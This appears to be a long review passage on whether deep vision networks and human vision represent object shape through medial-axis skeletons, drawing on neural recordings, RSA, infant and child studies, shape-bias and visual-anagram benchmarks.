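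Listing the curvature around each outline doesn't solve the problem. Each outline has four straight sides and four right-angled corners, yet the skeletons differ. The first skeleton has a central segment 4 units long with two branches at each end. In the second, the segment is 2 units long. The third rectangle is a square, so the segment shrinks to a point and leaves two crossed diagonals.

The model that Pospisil and colleagues used also includes direction from the centre, which does distinguish the rectangles. The upper right corner is about 18 degrees above the horizontal in the first, 34 in the second and 45 in the third. Enough such units could therefore specify the outline, and hence the skeleton, except for overall size. But the network would still have to pair opposite sides and find the points halfway between them. Without that step, the skeleton could be decoded from these units,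 as it can from the original pixels, but the network would not represent it explicitly.

### Units tuned to solid limbs

*Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision* (Srinath, Emonds and colleagues, 2021) describes a network's units in terms of medial axes. The researchers recorded from V4 neurons, then ran nearly the same experiment on the third layer of AlexNet, where they had found the units that best matched those neurons.

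Their stimuli were computer-generated solid objects made of two to four joined limbs, each with its own medial axis and thickness. For each unit, they ran two independent searches of 20 generations, like those Hung and colleagues used for monkey neurons. They described each object by the position, direction and thickness of its shafts (the long parts of its limbs), junctions and terminations (the ends of its limbs). They then averaged these descriptions, weighting each by the unit's response, to find which features went with strong responses. Finally, they multiplied the averages from the two searches to keep only the features that emerged in both.

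For most of the 376 units analysed, the resulting description correlated above 0.5 with the unit's responses. Descriptions based on shafts did somewhat better than those based on junctions or terminations. One unit preferred shafts tilted towards the top right, another preferred thick shafts that ended in a sharp point at the top left, and a third responded to thin hooks.

The researchers also compared each unit's responses to shaded objects with its responses to flat silhouettes of the same objects, using the index

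$$SP = \frac{\sum r_s - \sum r_p}{\max\left(\sum r_s,\ \sum r_p\right)},$$

where $r_s$ is the response to a solid version and $r_p$ the response to a flat one. The average over the 376 units was 0.15. At that value, a unit's total response to the flat versions is 85 percent of its response to the solid ones. The distribution was similar to that in V4, where 94 of 143 neurons preferred solid shapes.

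These results support the claim that AlexNet's units are sensitive to limb-like parts, but they are weaker evidence for a skeleton, mainly because the experimenters built all the objects from medial-axis pieces and then described the responses in the same terms. A unit that detects two nearby edges running towards the top right would respond to limbs in that direction, and the experimenters would describe it as tuned to a shaft. Srinath and colleagues compare their three limb-based descriptions with each other but not with one based on boundary curvature.

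The two kinds of description can overlap, because the end of a limb is also a convex part of the boundary. Pospisil and colleagues' second-layer unit responded most strongly to a sharp point at the upper left. Srinath and colleagues' second example unit, in the next layer of the same type of network, responded most strongly to a limb with a sharp end at the upper left. Both units could be responding to the same feature. An experimenter could test this by keeping the point the same and changing the limb behind it.

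The preferences for thickness are also hard to interpret. The second example preferred thick shafts and the third preferred thin junctions. These preferences might reflect pieces of the medial axis transform, which includes the radius, or they might come from detecting edges a certain distance apart. The study also doesn't report the same analysis for an untrained network, and Pospisil and colleagues' result of 14 percent suggests that random weights alone could produce some good fits.

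The preference for solid objects isn't evidence of a skeleton either. A silhouette has the same outline as the shaded object, and therefore the same two-dimensional medial axis, but the second example unit hardly responded to silhouettes, so its response must have depended on shading. In monkeys, the preference for solid shapes persisted, on average, when differences between the two eyes' views were the only cue to depth. AlexNet receives a single image, so it couldn't be tested this way.

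In a follow-up, *Shape processing algorithms in V4 derived from neural network models*, Chen, Srinath and Connor (2025) traced the third-layer responses back through AlexNet's first two layers. From this, they predicted that V4 neurons tuned to solid fragments depend almost entirely on gradual changes in brightness, rather than colour, across the image. The third-layer units may use the same changes. Shading on a rounded limb produces them, but so does a blurred silhouette, which can imitate a skeleton when all the limbs have similar widths. Outline drawings of the same objects at several widths would help separate these explanations, because they keep the limbs but remove the shading and the filled interior.

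## Do networks treat objects with the same skeleton as similar?

A network that represents skeletons should respond similarly to a thin object and a thick one whose parts join in the same places. Researchers can test this by comparing the network's activations for whole objects, without having to find the skeleton in any particular unit. The standard method is representational similarity analysis (RSA).

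To apply this method, a researcher takes one system, such as a network layer, and computes the distance between its activations for every pair of objects. The researcher then correlates these distances with a second set for the same pairs, which can come from another network, a brain region, people's judgements of how alike the objects look, or a hypothesis about which objects should be close together. Because only the distances are compared, the two systems don't need matching parts.

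RSA and probes can give different results. *Representational geometry*, a review, reports that in human colour vision, colour was easiest to decode from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but the distances between colours resembled the ones people perceive only in V4, a later area. A network could likewise contain a lot of information about skeletons and still place objects with the same skeleton far apart.

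### Two skeletons crossed with two surface forms

Suppose an experimenter draws objects with one of two skeletons, A or B, and one of two surface forms, 1 (straight-sided limbs) or 2 (bulging limbs). This gives four objects, A1, A2, B1 and B2, and six pairs. If only skeleton or only surface form matters, the distance between two objects is 0 when they share that feature and 1 otherwise. The last column shows a system in which both matter, but surface form matters twice as much.

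| Pair | Skeleton only | Surface form only | Both, surface form doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B1 and B2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A1 and B1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A2 and B2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A1 and B2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A2 and B1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The skeleton list is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the surface-form list is (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1). Each has a mean of 2/3 and a variance of 2/9. Both lists contain a 1 for only two of the six pairs, so their covariance is 2/6 − 4/9, or −1/9, and their correlation is

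$$r = \frac{-1/9}{2/9} = -0.5.$$

The two predictions are negatively correlated because two different objects can't share both a skeleton and a surface form. Every pair that is similar under one prediction is therefore dissimilar under the other.

This can hide a real effect of the skeleton. In the last column, the average distance is 2 both for pairs with the same skeleton and for pairs with different skeletons. The correlation with the skeleton list is zero, even though changing the skeleton always adds 1 to the distance. An experimenter who used only the skeleton list would wrongly conclude that the system ignores skeletons.

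One remedy is a regression that uses both lists at once to predict the distances. Here it recovers the correct weights of 1 for the skeleton and 2 for surface form. The other is to keep only pairs whose surface forms differ. Among those, the distance is 2 when the skeletons match and 3 when they don't.

But four objects are too few for a significance test. They can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so randomly assigned skeletons would give the true pairing a third of the time. Real experiments use more objects and must also control for other properties that change with the skeleton, such as the positions of edges in the image.

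### What adults judge to be similar

In *Skeletal descriptions of shape provide unique perceptual information for object recognition*, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2019) tested whether skeletons predict people's judgements better than other models of vision do. They generated 150 solid objects by computer, giving each of 30 three-segment skeletons five surface forms. To measure the distance between two skeletons, they aligned the pair and averaged the distance from each point on one to the nearest point on the other. They already had the skeletons' coordinates, so they didn't need to extract the skeletons from images.

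In the first experiment, 42 adults saw two objects side by side, sometimes from different angles, and decided whether they were the same object. The two always had the same surface form. The researchers treated two objects as similar if people often confused them.

Skeletal distance alone explained 9 percent of the variance in these judgements. The four rival models each explained between 6 and 11 percent. They were AlexNet; Gabor-jet and GIST, which summarise the edges in an image; and HMAX, a layered model inspired by visual cortex. Because people's judgements were noisy, even a perfect model would have explained only about 25 percent.

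The models overlap, so the researchers also calculated the share that only the skeleton could explain:

$$\text{unique share} = R^2_{\text{all models}} - R^2_{\text{all except skeleton}}.$$

Together, the five models explained 20.5 percent of the variance. The skeleton model uniquely explained 6.6 percentage points, about a third of that total. It explained 9 points when used as the only predictor, so the other four models could account for only about 2.4 of those points.

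The experimenters deliberately gave the objects different skeletons, so a skeletal model was bound to have some predictive power. Ayzenberg and Lourenco reply that the objects also differed in other ways, since each rival model could tell them apart with more than 75 percent accuracy. That is a fair answer, but the 6.6-point figure still depends on how much these skeletons varied, and it could be larger or smaller for everyday objects.

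In a second experiment, they slid one segment along another in steps of 10 percent of its length. The rough arrangement stayed the same, so a segment that stuck out from the side of another still did. People were told to ignore exact positions, but they were less likely to call two objects the same the further the segment had moved. This suggests that they registered distances along the skeleton as well as the rough arrangement.

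A third experiment tested whether people rely more on skeleton or surface form when the two conflict. Another 39 adults saw a sample object and chose which of two others belonged to the same category. When only one cue was available, they matched skeletons correctly 88 percent of the time and surface forms 78 percent. When one choice shared the sample's skeleton and the other its surface form, they tended to choose the one with the same skeleton. This preference was modest for some surface forms. In the weakest case, they chose the skeleton match 58 percent of the time, which wasn't statistically significant.

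AlexNet and the other rivals did much better at predicting how easily people told surface forms apart. Their correlations with people's performance were between 0.63 and 0.77 for surface forms and between 0.25 and 0.32 for skeletons. The two ranges come from different groups of objects, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the idea that AlexNet's distances reflect surface form more than skeleton.

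### What the brain adds, and how much depends on the rival network

*Skeletal representations of shape in the human visual cortex* (Ayzenberg, Kamps and colleagues, 2022) applied RSA to 12 of these objects, made from six skeletons and two surface forms. Twenty adults viewed the objects during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates activity in small blocks of brain tissue from changes in blood oxygen. For each brain region, the researchers measured how much the activity patterns differed between the objects in each of the 66 pairs.

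Skeletal distance correlated with these differences in every early visual area from V1 to V4, and in LO, a region at the side of the brain that responds more to intact objects than to scrambled ones. These correlations are weak evidence on their own, because the overlap the researchers report between the models implies that the four rivals could together predict about 62 percent of the variation in skeletal distance.

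Once the analysis included the rivals, the skeleton added significant information only in V3 and LO. Its unique share was 6.0 percent of the explained variance in V3 and 27.4 percent in LO. (The comparable figure for people's judgements in the 2019 study is about 33 percent, since the 6.6 points were a share of all the variance.)

The result in LO depended on which network the skeleton was compared with. When the researchers replaced AlexNet with VGG-19, a larger network from 2014, the skeleton's unique share in LO fell by roughly half, to 14 percent, and was no longer significant. The share hardly changed in V3, and it remained significant under several other definitions of LO. The unique share therefore measures only what the skeleton explains beyond the chosen network, and a more recent network might reduce it further.

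The skeletal model may also have had an advantage because it used the objects' three-dimensional structure, while the networks received only flat images. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with medial axes computed from the objects' silhouettes. The skeleton's share was slightly higher, at 10.7 percent in V3 and 28.4 percent in LO, so access to depth doesn't explain the model's success.

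They also used the second remedy from the four-object example, keeping only the 36 pairs whose surface forms differed. Skeletal distance still correlated with activity in V3 (0.77) and LO (0.47), and remained the best predictor when the other predictors were included. This is good evidence that people's brains group these objects by something close to their skeletons.

This evidence about networks is only indirect. Both studies use AlexNet as a competitor to the skeletal model and test whether the skeleton explains something about people that the network does not. A network could do worse in that comparison even if it computed skeletons. RSA normally gives every unit equal weight, so if most units in a layer respond to surface form, their differences can swamp a skeleton signal carried by the rest, as in the last column of the first table.

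### Infants and four networks

*Perception of an object's global shape*, the infant study mentioned earlier, tested networks more directly by comparing four of them with 82 infants on the same videos of the three-segment objects.

Infants can't say which objects look alike, but they look less at things they have seen repeatedly. The researchers showed each infant one slowly turning object until the infant's looking time had dropped by half, then alternated two new objects. Both new objects had a different surface form from the first, and one also had a different skeleton. In the example's notation, an infant who had grown used to A1 then saw A2 and B2.

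In Experiment 1, 25 of 34 infants looked longer at the object with the new skeleton. In Experiment 2, the researchers changed the skeleton only by sliding one segment halfway along the central one, so both objects still had two segments on either side of a third. Of the 48 infants, 33 looked longer at the object with the new skeleton. The infants could also see the difference between surface forms, because they looked longer at the object with the old skeleton when it first appeared than they had at the end of the familiar video.

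Two of the networks were versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. ResNet-IN learned from ordinary photographs, and ResNet-SIN from photographs with altered textures. The third, CorNet-S, is a recurrent network modelled on the visual cortex of primates. The fourth, ResNext-SAY, learned without labels from videos recorded by head cameras worn by three infants.

To imitate the infants' loss of interest, the researchers trained a small decoder to rebuild the first video from each network's output, keeping the network's weights fixed. They stopped when the error had halved, then measured how much it rose for each new object. The score was the rise for the object with the new skeleton divided by the sum of the two rises, with chance at 0.5. If the error rose by 3 for B2 and by 1 for A2, the score would be 0.75.

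In a second test, both new objects had a new skeleton, and one kept the original surface form. The table shows which systems scored above chance. The skeletal model is an algorithm that extracts a pruned medial axis, the pixel model compares raw images, and FlowNet is a network that estimates motion.

| System | Skeleton, Exp. 1 | Skeleton, Exp. 2 | Surface form, Exp. 1 objects | Surface form, Exp. 2 objects |
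|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeletal model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pixel model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| FlowNet | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| ResNet-IN | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet-SIN | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| CorNet-S | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ResNext-SAY | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

In Experiment 2, all four networks classified the objects by surface form, but none classified them by skeleton above chance. All four had classified objects across changes in surface form in Experiment 1, so the paper's conclusion that they could not do this is too strong. They failed only when the skeletons differed more subtly. The failure was also found with only four objects, which combined two skeletons with two surface forms.

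The surface-form scores show that changing the skeleton also affected the networks' outputs. If it had made no difference to a network's output, the object with the original surface form would have produced no rise in error and the score would have been 1. The scores for the Experiment 2 objects were between 0.67 and 0.74, which means that changing the skeleton alone raised the error by roughly a third to a half as much as changing both the skeleton and the surface form. Once the surface form was new, however, changing the skeleton as well made no reliable further difference.

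### Were the same-skeleton objects just closer in pixels?

The table also shows that the pixel model passed and failed exactly the same tests as the skeletal model. This is relevant to an objection that nearly prevented the publication of *Perception of an object’s global shape is best described by a model*. The journal eLife initially rejected the paper and printed the reviews with the final version.

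One reviewer compared the pixels in screenshots of the objects. In 7 of 10 comparisons, an object was more similar to the one with the same skeleton and a different surface form than to any object with another skeleton. The infants might therefore have been responding to ordinary visual similarity. Another reviewer pointed out that the design makes this likely. An infant used to A1 saw A2, which differed only in surface form, and B2, which differed in both skeleton and surface form. B2 would be less like A1 on almost any measure of visual similarity.

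The researchers agreed that the objects with the familiar skeleton were closer in pixels, but replied that infants may not notice a numerical difference between images, and that the infants had noticed both new objects about equally when they first appeared. They also added the pixel model to the study, where it scored above chance in both experiments but significantly below the infants and the skeletal model.

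This answers the claim that pixels explain everything, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of visual similarity. The evidence that infants noticed both objects equally is also weak in Experiment 2, where average looking times on the first test trial were 6.87 and 10.83 seconds. That difference wasn't significant, but the Bayes factor of 0.69 is only slight evidence for no difference. Motion is another possible explanation, since FlowNet's scores didn't differ significantly from the infants'. The first reviewer suggested rotating the objects, which would change the pixels a lot but leave the skeleton intact, and the researchers agreed that future studies should try this.

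If the objection is right that pixels alone are enough to pass, the networks' success in Experiment 1 isn't evidence of a skeleton. Their failure in Experiment 2 is more informative, because it means their outputs made less use of a difference present in the raw images.

Even this comparison isn't entirely equal. For the four networks, the researchers trained only the decoder during the first video. For the skeletal, pixel and FlowNet models, they also trained an extra layer of features, so only these models could adapt their features to the object.

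### Missing from the output, or missing from the network?

The infant study describes the four networks from the start as models that do not represent the skeleton and uses them as a contrast to the skeletal model, so it doesn't test whether they contain skeletons. The researchers also took activations only from each network's penultimate layer, so they could have missed a skeleton in an earlier layer.

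The choice of layer matters a great deal because the chosen layer averages each unit's activation map over all positions in the image. If a unit in an earlier layer marked the medial axis perfectly, its average would depend on how much of the image the axis covered, but not on where the axis ran. In Experiment 2, the researchers slid one segment along another, which moves part of the skeleton without changing its length much. The average would hardly change, so a network with a perfect map of the skeleton could still fail the test.

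Units that respond to a larger arrangement, such as two segments joined at a particular place, could preserve the difference after averaging. The result suggests that such units, if they exist, had little influence on the outputs of these four networks. Testing earlier layers would require computing the distances at every layer before averaging over positions, and controlling for pixels and surface form. Repeating this in an untrained network would show how much of any effect came from training.

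### Networks whose similarities do resemble people's

Other experiments have found that trained networks and people agree well about shape. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, tested CaffeNet (a version of AlexNet), VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, all trained to name objects in photographs. The networks named far fewer everyday objects correctly from silhouettes than from colour drawings, but still performed well above chance.

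The similarity test used nine unfamiliar shapes, covering every combination of three overall proportions (tall, square or wide) and three kinds of features (spiky, smooth or block-like). People grouped the shapes by their features, although the tall shapes overlapped more with each other in pixels. The networks' correlation with people's judgements rose gradually from layer to layer, while their correlation with pixel differences dropped sharply in the upper layers.

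The researchers then tested 36 unfamiliar letters from six invented fonts. People rated how similar the letters looked, and the networks predicted these ratings as well as the noise in the ratings allowed. None of these networks had been trained on such shapes, so training to name objects in photographs was apparently enough to make the similarities between shapes in the networks partly match those people see.

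This agreement can be reconciled with the infant study by looking at which properties varied. Spiky, smooth and block-like features describe the outline, so they resemble surface form more than the arrangement of limbs. Letters in one font share a stroke style even when the strokes join differently. The abstract also reports that the networks were sensitive to non-accidental properties, such as straight or curved edges, which stay recognisable from most viewpoints. The surface forms in the infant study differed in several of these properties, including taper and bulge. A network sensitive to them might match people's judgements of spiky and smooth shapes and still group the three-segment objects by surface form.

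A comparison with monkeys has a similar limitation. In *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels used simple flat shapes, some regular and some irregular, with straight or curved boundaries. AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 distinguished the shapes in much the same way as neurons in monkey inferotemporal cortex. The match was closest in the deep convolutional layers, while human judgements matched the last layers best. Untrained networks matched the neurons less well in the deep convolutional layers, which shows that training increased the resemblance. The other studies lack this control. But networks and neurons could both be sensitive to straight and curved boundaries without representing a medial axis.

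### Newer networks and four-sided shapes

All the networks in these comparisons are old for the field. AlexNet dates from 2012, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet from 2014, and the four in the infant study from about 2016 to 2020. A more recent study gives reason to doubt that these results hold for current networks.

*A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain* (Sablé-Meyer et al., 2026) used 11 four-sided shapes that ranged from a square to an irregular quadrilateral. In an online test, 330 people clicked on the odd one out in grids of nine shapes. The researchers counted two shapes as different if people found the odd one out quickly and accurately.

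They first compared people's results with CorNet-S, one of the networks from the infant study, and with a list of geometric features such as right angles, parallel sides and equal lengths. Both helped predict which shapes people confused, but the geometric features had 3.6 times as much weight.

They then measured the distance between skeletons in two ways. The first aligns the skeletons and measures how far apart they are, much as Ayzenberg and Lourenco did. The second compares the lengths and angles of matching branches. Both predicted people's results better than chance, but neither predicted them better than the convolutional networks did. The two measures didn't correlate significantly with each other across the 11 shapes. A claim that a system groups objects "by skeleton" therefore depends on how the researcher compares skeletons, as well as on the pruning rule.

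The researchers explain the poor results by noting that all the shapes except the square have skeletons with the same connections, differing only in branch lengths and angles. This isn't quite true of the exact medial axis, because a rhombus, like a square, contains a circle that touches all four sides, so its skeleton is also two crossed diagonals. But their general point holds, since the skeletons of four-sided shapes vary much less than those of animals or tools. People may well use skeletons for animals but rely on angles and parallel sides for quadrilaterals.

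DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels, did much better than CorNet-S. The distances in its last layer closely resembled people's. DINOv2's distances correlated at 0.78 with the predictions from geometric features and at 0.56 with CorNet-S's distances, so it seems to combine both kinds of information. The transformer design may not be the reason, because the researchers obtained similar results with both ViT, another transformer, and ConvNeXT, a convolutional network with about 800 million weights that was trained on two billion images. For these two, they report comparisons with magnetoencephalography, which records magnetic fields from brain activity. The training images probably included many drawings and geometric figures.

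So at least one apparent limit of older networks disappeared in newer, larger ones. This doesn't show that the newer networks represent skeletons, since skeletal distances didn't predict people's results well. To find out whether the newer networks have overcome the failure in the infant study, researchers would have to test them on objects like that study's, whose skeletons and surface forms vary separately.

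### Why matching distances don't imply matching mechanisms

Even if a newer network's distances between objects matched the skeletal model's perfectly, the network might not compute a skeleton, because different features can produce identical distances.

If three objects have a limb attached 0, 1 and 2 units along the body, the pairwise distances between the attachment points are 1, 1 and 2. If the objects also contain 10, 11 and 12 units of black, the pairwise differences in blackness are 1, 1 and 2 too. A system that measured only the amount of black would then correlate perfectly with one that located the limb.

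Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues call this a mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022). They found that such confounds in a set of images can give a high RSA score to two systems that demonstrably work in different ways, and that the score can change with the choice of images. A high score is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter has identified the plausible confounds and varied them independently of the property of interest.

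Crossing skeleton with surface form controls for only one confound. In the three-limb example, the experimenter could vary the limbs' thickness so that blackness no longer increased with the limb's position. This would change the distances produced by a system that measured blackness, but not those produced by one that located the limb. Position in the frame, overall length and the distance between edges could also be mistaken for the skeleton, and each would need to be controlled for in the same way.

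## Do networks use an object's overall shape or only local cues?

Rearranging an object's parts changes its skeleton, because the branches then join in different places. If a network gives an object the same name however its parts are arranged, it can't be relying on a skeleton to name it. But a network that does respond to the arrangement isn't necessarily using a skeleton. For example, a cup has its handle at the side and a bucket has one over the top. A network could tell them apart by their skeletons, or just by whether a handle-like curve lies beside or above the rest of the object.

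Tests of arrangement can therefore provide evidence against skeletons more easily than evidence for them. Most of these tests also measure only what a network uses to name objects, so a network that fails could still contain a skeleton that doesn't affect its answers.

### One set of shapes, drawn five ways

The best-known negative results come from *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018). They tested AlexNet and VGG-19 and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five most likely out of 1,000. The table shows how VGG-19, the better of the two, did on 20 animal shapes and 20 artifact shapes.

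| How the shapes were drawn | Correct out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Black on white | 20 |
| Red on white | 9 |
| Filled with another object's texture | 8 |
| White on black | 7 |
| Outline only | 3 |

A shape has the same medial axis in all five versions, so a network that named these objects by their skeletons should have done about equally well on each. VGG-19 may have done best on black silhouettes because they resemble photographs of objects against a bright sky. The network could still have used skeletons to some extent if its errors came from an earlier step, such as separating an unfamiliar-looking object from its background.

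In the last experiment, Baker and colleagues tested the role of part arrangement with six black silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. They first rearranged each object's parts, keeping most of the local outline intact. VGG-19 still labelled five of the six correctly, and it labelled the shirt "sweatshirt". People who saw the rearranged objects for one second named only 23 percent of them. The researchers then restored the original arrangement and cut small, saw-like teeth into the outlines. VGG-19 labelled none of these correctly, while people named 92 percent.

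The teeth hardly affect a pruned skeleton, but rearranging the parts changes it. A network that relied on a pruned skeleton would have behaved much as people did, but VGG-19 did the opposite.

Six images are very few, though, and the teeth introduced a misleading cue. VGG-19 often labelled the serrated objects as poodles or other curly-haired dogs, so the fur-like edges may have overridden whatever else it had detected. Baker and colleagues use the term "latency problem" for the possibility that a network contains information about shape that other cues overshadow. The average probability of the correct label was also 2.26 times higher before the parts were rearranged. The difference could reflect a weak sensitivity to arrangement, or just damage to the outline where the parts were cut. The paper's conclusion that such networks "do not appear to represent global shape at all" therefore goes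 further than its experiments, which show mainly that VGG-19 could name objects without global shape.

### Why a high shape-bias score isn't enough

In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced a test that became the standard measure of whether networks prefer shape or texture. Its images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. According to Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, people go by shape about 95 percent of the time, while standard networks such as ResNet-50 favour the texture on 70 to 80 percent of trials. The score, called shape bias, ignores all answers that match neither object:

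$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}.$$

A network can score well on shape bias while recognising almost nothing. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations in Deep Neural Network*, report that an untrained AlexNet had a shape bias of 0.466, higher than that of many trained networks, although it named the shape correctly in only 5.75 percent of images. The test has 16 categories, so a network that guesses will choose the shape's category in about 6 percent of images and the texture's category about as often, which gives a shape bias of about 0.5.

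One proposed measure is the square root of the shape bias multiplied by the proportion of images in which the network's label matches the shape. For the untrained AlexNet, this is √(0.466 × 0.0575), or 0.164. Of more than 100 trained networks, none gave a label matching the shape in more than 52.5 percent of images. The researchers also found that when shape bias rose, at least half of the rise came from networks responding less to texture.

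A network could name every shape correctly without using a skeleton. It might, for example, identify a cat from its pointed ears alone. A test that sets texture against everything else about an object can't show whether the network uses the arrangement of the parts or only the parts themselves.

### The same pieces in two arrangements

To tell whether a network uses overall shape or only local cues, an experimenter has to keep an object's parts but rearrange them. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) cut animal silhouettes in half across the middle, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves, so a horse's hind legs might end up under its neck. According to EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing*, a summary of the study, these "Frankensteins" confused people but not networks.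 Doshi and colleagues point out that flipping half of a symmetrical animal changes nothing, and that silhouettes can hide small differences in arrangement.

Their own test uses visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. In one arrangement the pieces might form a wolf, and in the other an elephant. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at a time, produces both at once. Each step of the process has three parts:

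1. The model estimates what noise to remove so that the picture looks more like a wolf.
2. The program rearranges the pieces, and the model estimates what to remove so that the result looks more like an elephant.
3. The program moves the second estimate back into the first arrangement, adds the two estimates together and uses the sum to update the picture.

The test has 72 pairs of pictures, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network scores on a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly. Random guessing would achieve this 1 time in 81. A network that relied only on which pieces were present would give both pictures the same label and score zero.

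Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. The table compares four of them and lists their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Network | Training task | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Anagram pairs correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Match images to text | 75.0 | 77.8 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Learn from images without labels | 84.1 | 61.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Name objects | 76.4 | 23.6 |
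| BagNet-33 | Name objects from windows of 33 pixels | 61.3 | 5.5 |

The best networks, DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, came close to people's scores. The claim that deep networks ignore arrangement is therefore no longer true in general, though it still fairly describes some, such as ResNet-50, which got 16.7 percent of pairs right. The top three belong to some of the same families as the networks that best separated objects from backgrounds when their textures changed.

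SigLIP and the ordinary ViT-B/16 have the same basic design and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, yet SigLIP solved 56 pairs and the ordinary network solved 17. This suggests that training caused the difference, but we can't attribute it to the training task alone because the two networks also learned from different images. They also produced their answers differently, with SigLIP comparing each picture with written category names and the ordinary network using its 1,000 ImageNet labels.

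Three methods known to raise shape bias made little difference to the anagram scores: training on altered textures, training on images with small changes designed to cause errors, and keeping only the most active units in each layer. Across all the networks, shape bias accounted for about 41 percent of the variation in anagram scores.

### What the anagram results say about mechanism

A network might solve anagrams without using the whole animal, by picking up small clues where neighbouring pieces meet. BagNets test this because each of their units responds to a window only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. The three versions solved one, two and four of the 72 pairs, so clues that fit inside such a window are not enough.

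Networks could still be using clues of intermediate size. Each piece is 64 pixels wide, and an elephant's head might fit within four adjoining pieces. A network could recognise the head from the arrangement of those four pieces without detecting how the head joins the body, which is what a skeleton describes.

In a vision transformer, each patch takes in a weighted mixture of information from the others through a process called attention. Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention as the networks ran, one layer at a time. In one condition, each patch could draw only on patches within one or two steps of it, and in the other only on patches further away.

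DINOv2's score fell sharply when only nearby patches were available, most of all in the middle layers, but hardly changed when only distant patches were available. Restricting the ordinary ViT-B/16 to nearby patches had less effect, though its score was much lower to begin with.

This is good evidence that DINOv2 uses its middle layers to combine information from separate places. But "distant" meant more than two patches away, and two of DINOv2's 14-pixel patches cover 28 pixels, less than half the width of one anagram piece. The result therefore doesn't show whether the essential exchanges of information were between pieces or within a single piece.

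In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, activations were more similar for two pictures made of the same pieces than for two pictures of the same animal. By the last layers, activations were more similar for pictures of the same animal, and sharing the same pieces no longer mattered. In ResNet-50, pictures made of the same pieces had the more similar activations in every layer. However, a network that groups pictures of wolves must represent something wolves share, but this needn't be a skeleton, because a sitting wolf and a standing wolf can have quite different skeletons.

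Long-range attention between parts could produce all of these results. Suppose one patch contains a large ear, and attention brings in information that a trunk lies to its left and thick legs lie below. The network can then favour "elephant" from the parts and their rough positions, without computing which points lie midway between two edges. Anagrams can't distinguish this from a skeleton, because the two arrangements differ in both their part positions and their skeletons. Bending a limb would be more informative, because it moves the parts but leaves the branches of the skeleton connected as before.

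### Training that starts with poor vision

Networks can also come to rely more on shape if their training images start out blurry, grey and low in contrast, as the world looks to a newborn. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) combined decades of measurements of human eyesight into a training sequence that runs from birth to age 25, with images becoming sharper and more colourful. To imitate the slow development of contrast sensitivity, the program splits each image into wave patterns of different widths and deletes the weakest. The cut-off falls during training, so fainter patterns are gradually kept.

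On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, this training method raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.34 to between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the settings. The mildest version also raised accuracy from 63.0 percent with ordinary training to 65.0 percent. An intermediate version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost about 4 percentage points of accuracy.

Contrast had the largest effect when the researchers varied the three aspects of eyesight separately. The contrast sequence produced a shape bias of 0.73, compared with only 0.41 for the blur sequence. The same degraded images had a smaller effect when shown in a random order.

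Shape bias can be a misleading measure, so Lu and colleagues also used IllusionBench, 6,874 images in which the elements of a scene together form an abstract shape. A network can answer with either the shape or the scene. A ResNet-50 trained on altered textures is one of the most shape-biased networks by the standard measure, but it found the shape in only 14.3 percent of images, compared with 8.7 percent after ordinary training. A network can therefore have a high shape bias and still be poor at recognizing shapes that depend on how separate elements are arranged.

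The network trained with the strongest version of the developmental training found 36.2 percent of the shapes, more than any other network tested, including ChatGPT-4o (15.2 percent) and Gemini-2.0-flash (21.2 percent), which newer systems have since replaced. The network trained with the milder version found only 16.4 percent, although the same settings had doubled the shape bias on ecoset.

Sensitivity to rough patterns of light and dark would explain this improvement without a skeleton. Early in training, blur and the contrast cut-off remove fine texture but leave an object's broad layout, so the network has to learn coarse features. These features could also detect a shape formed by the large light and dark areas of a scene. Tests for skeletons in these networks therefore especially need the blurred-silhouette control.

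### Preschool children and broken outlines

Children recognise objects from sparse drawings after far less visual experience than most networks receive. In *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024) tested 128 children aged 3 to 5. Each child saw outlines that were complete, distorted or missing some of their contour. Each outline appeared for 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a distracting pattern before and after it. The child then chose between two names for the object.

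The 4- and 5-year-olds did better than chance with every kind of outline at every speed. The 3-year-olds did better than chance at every speed with complete outlines, but only at 200 milliseconds with distorted outlines and only at 250 milliseconds with incomplete ones.

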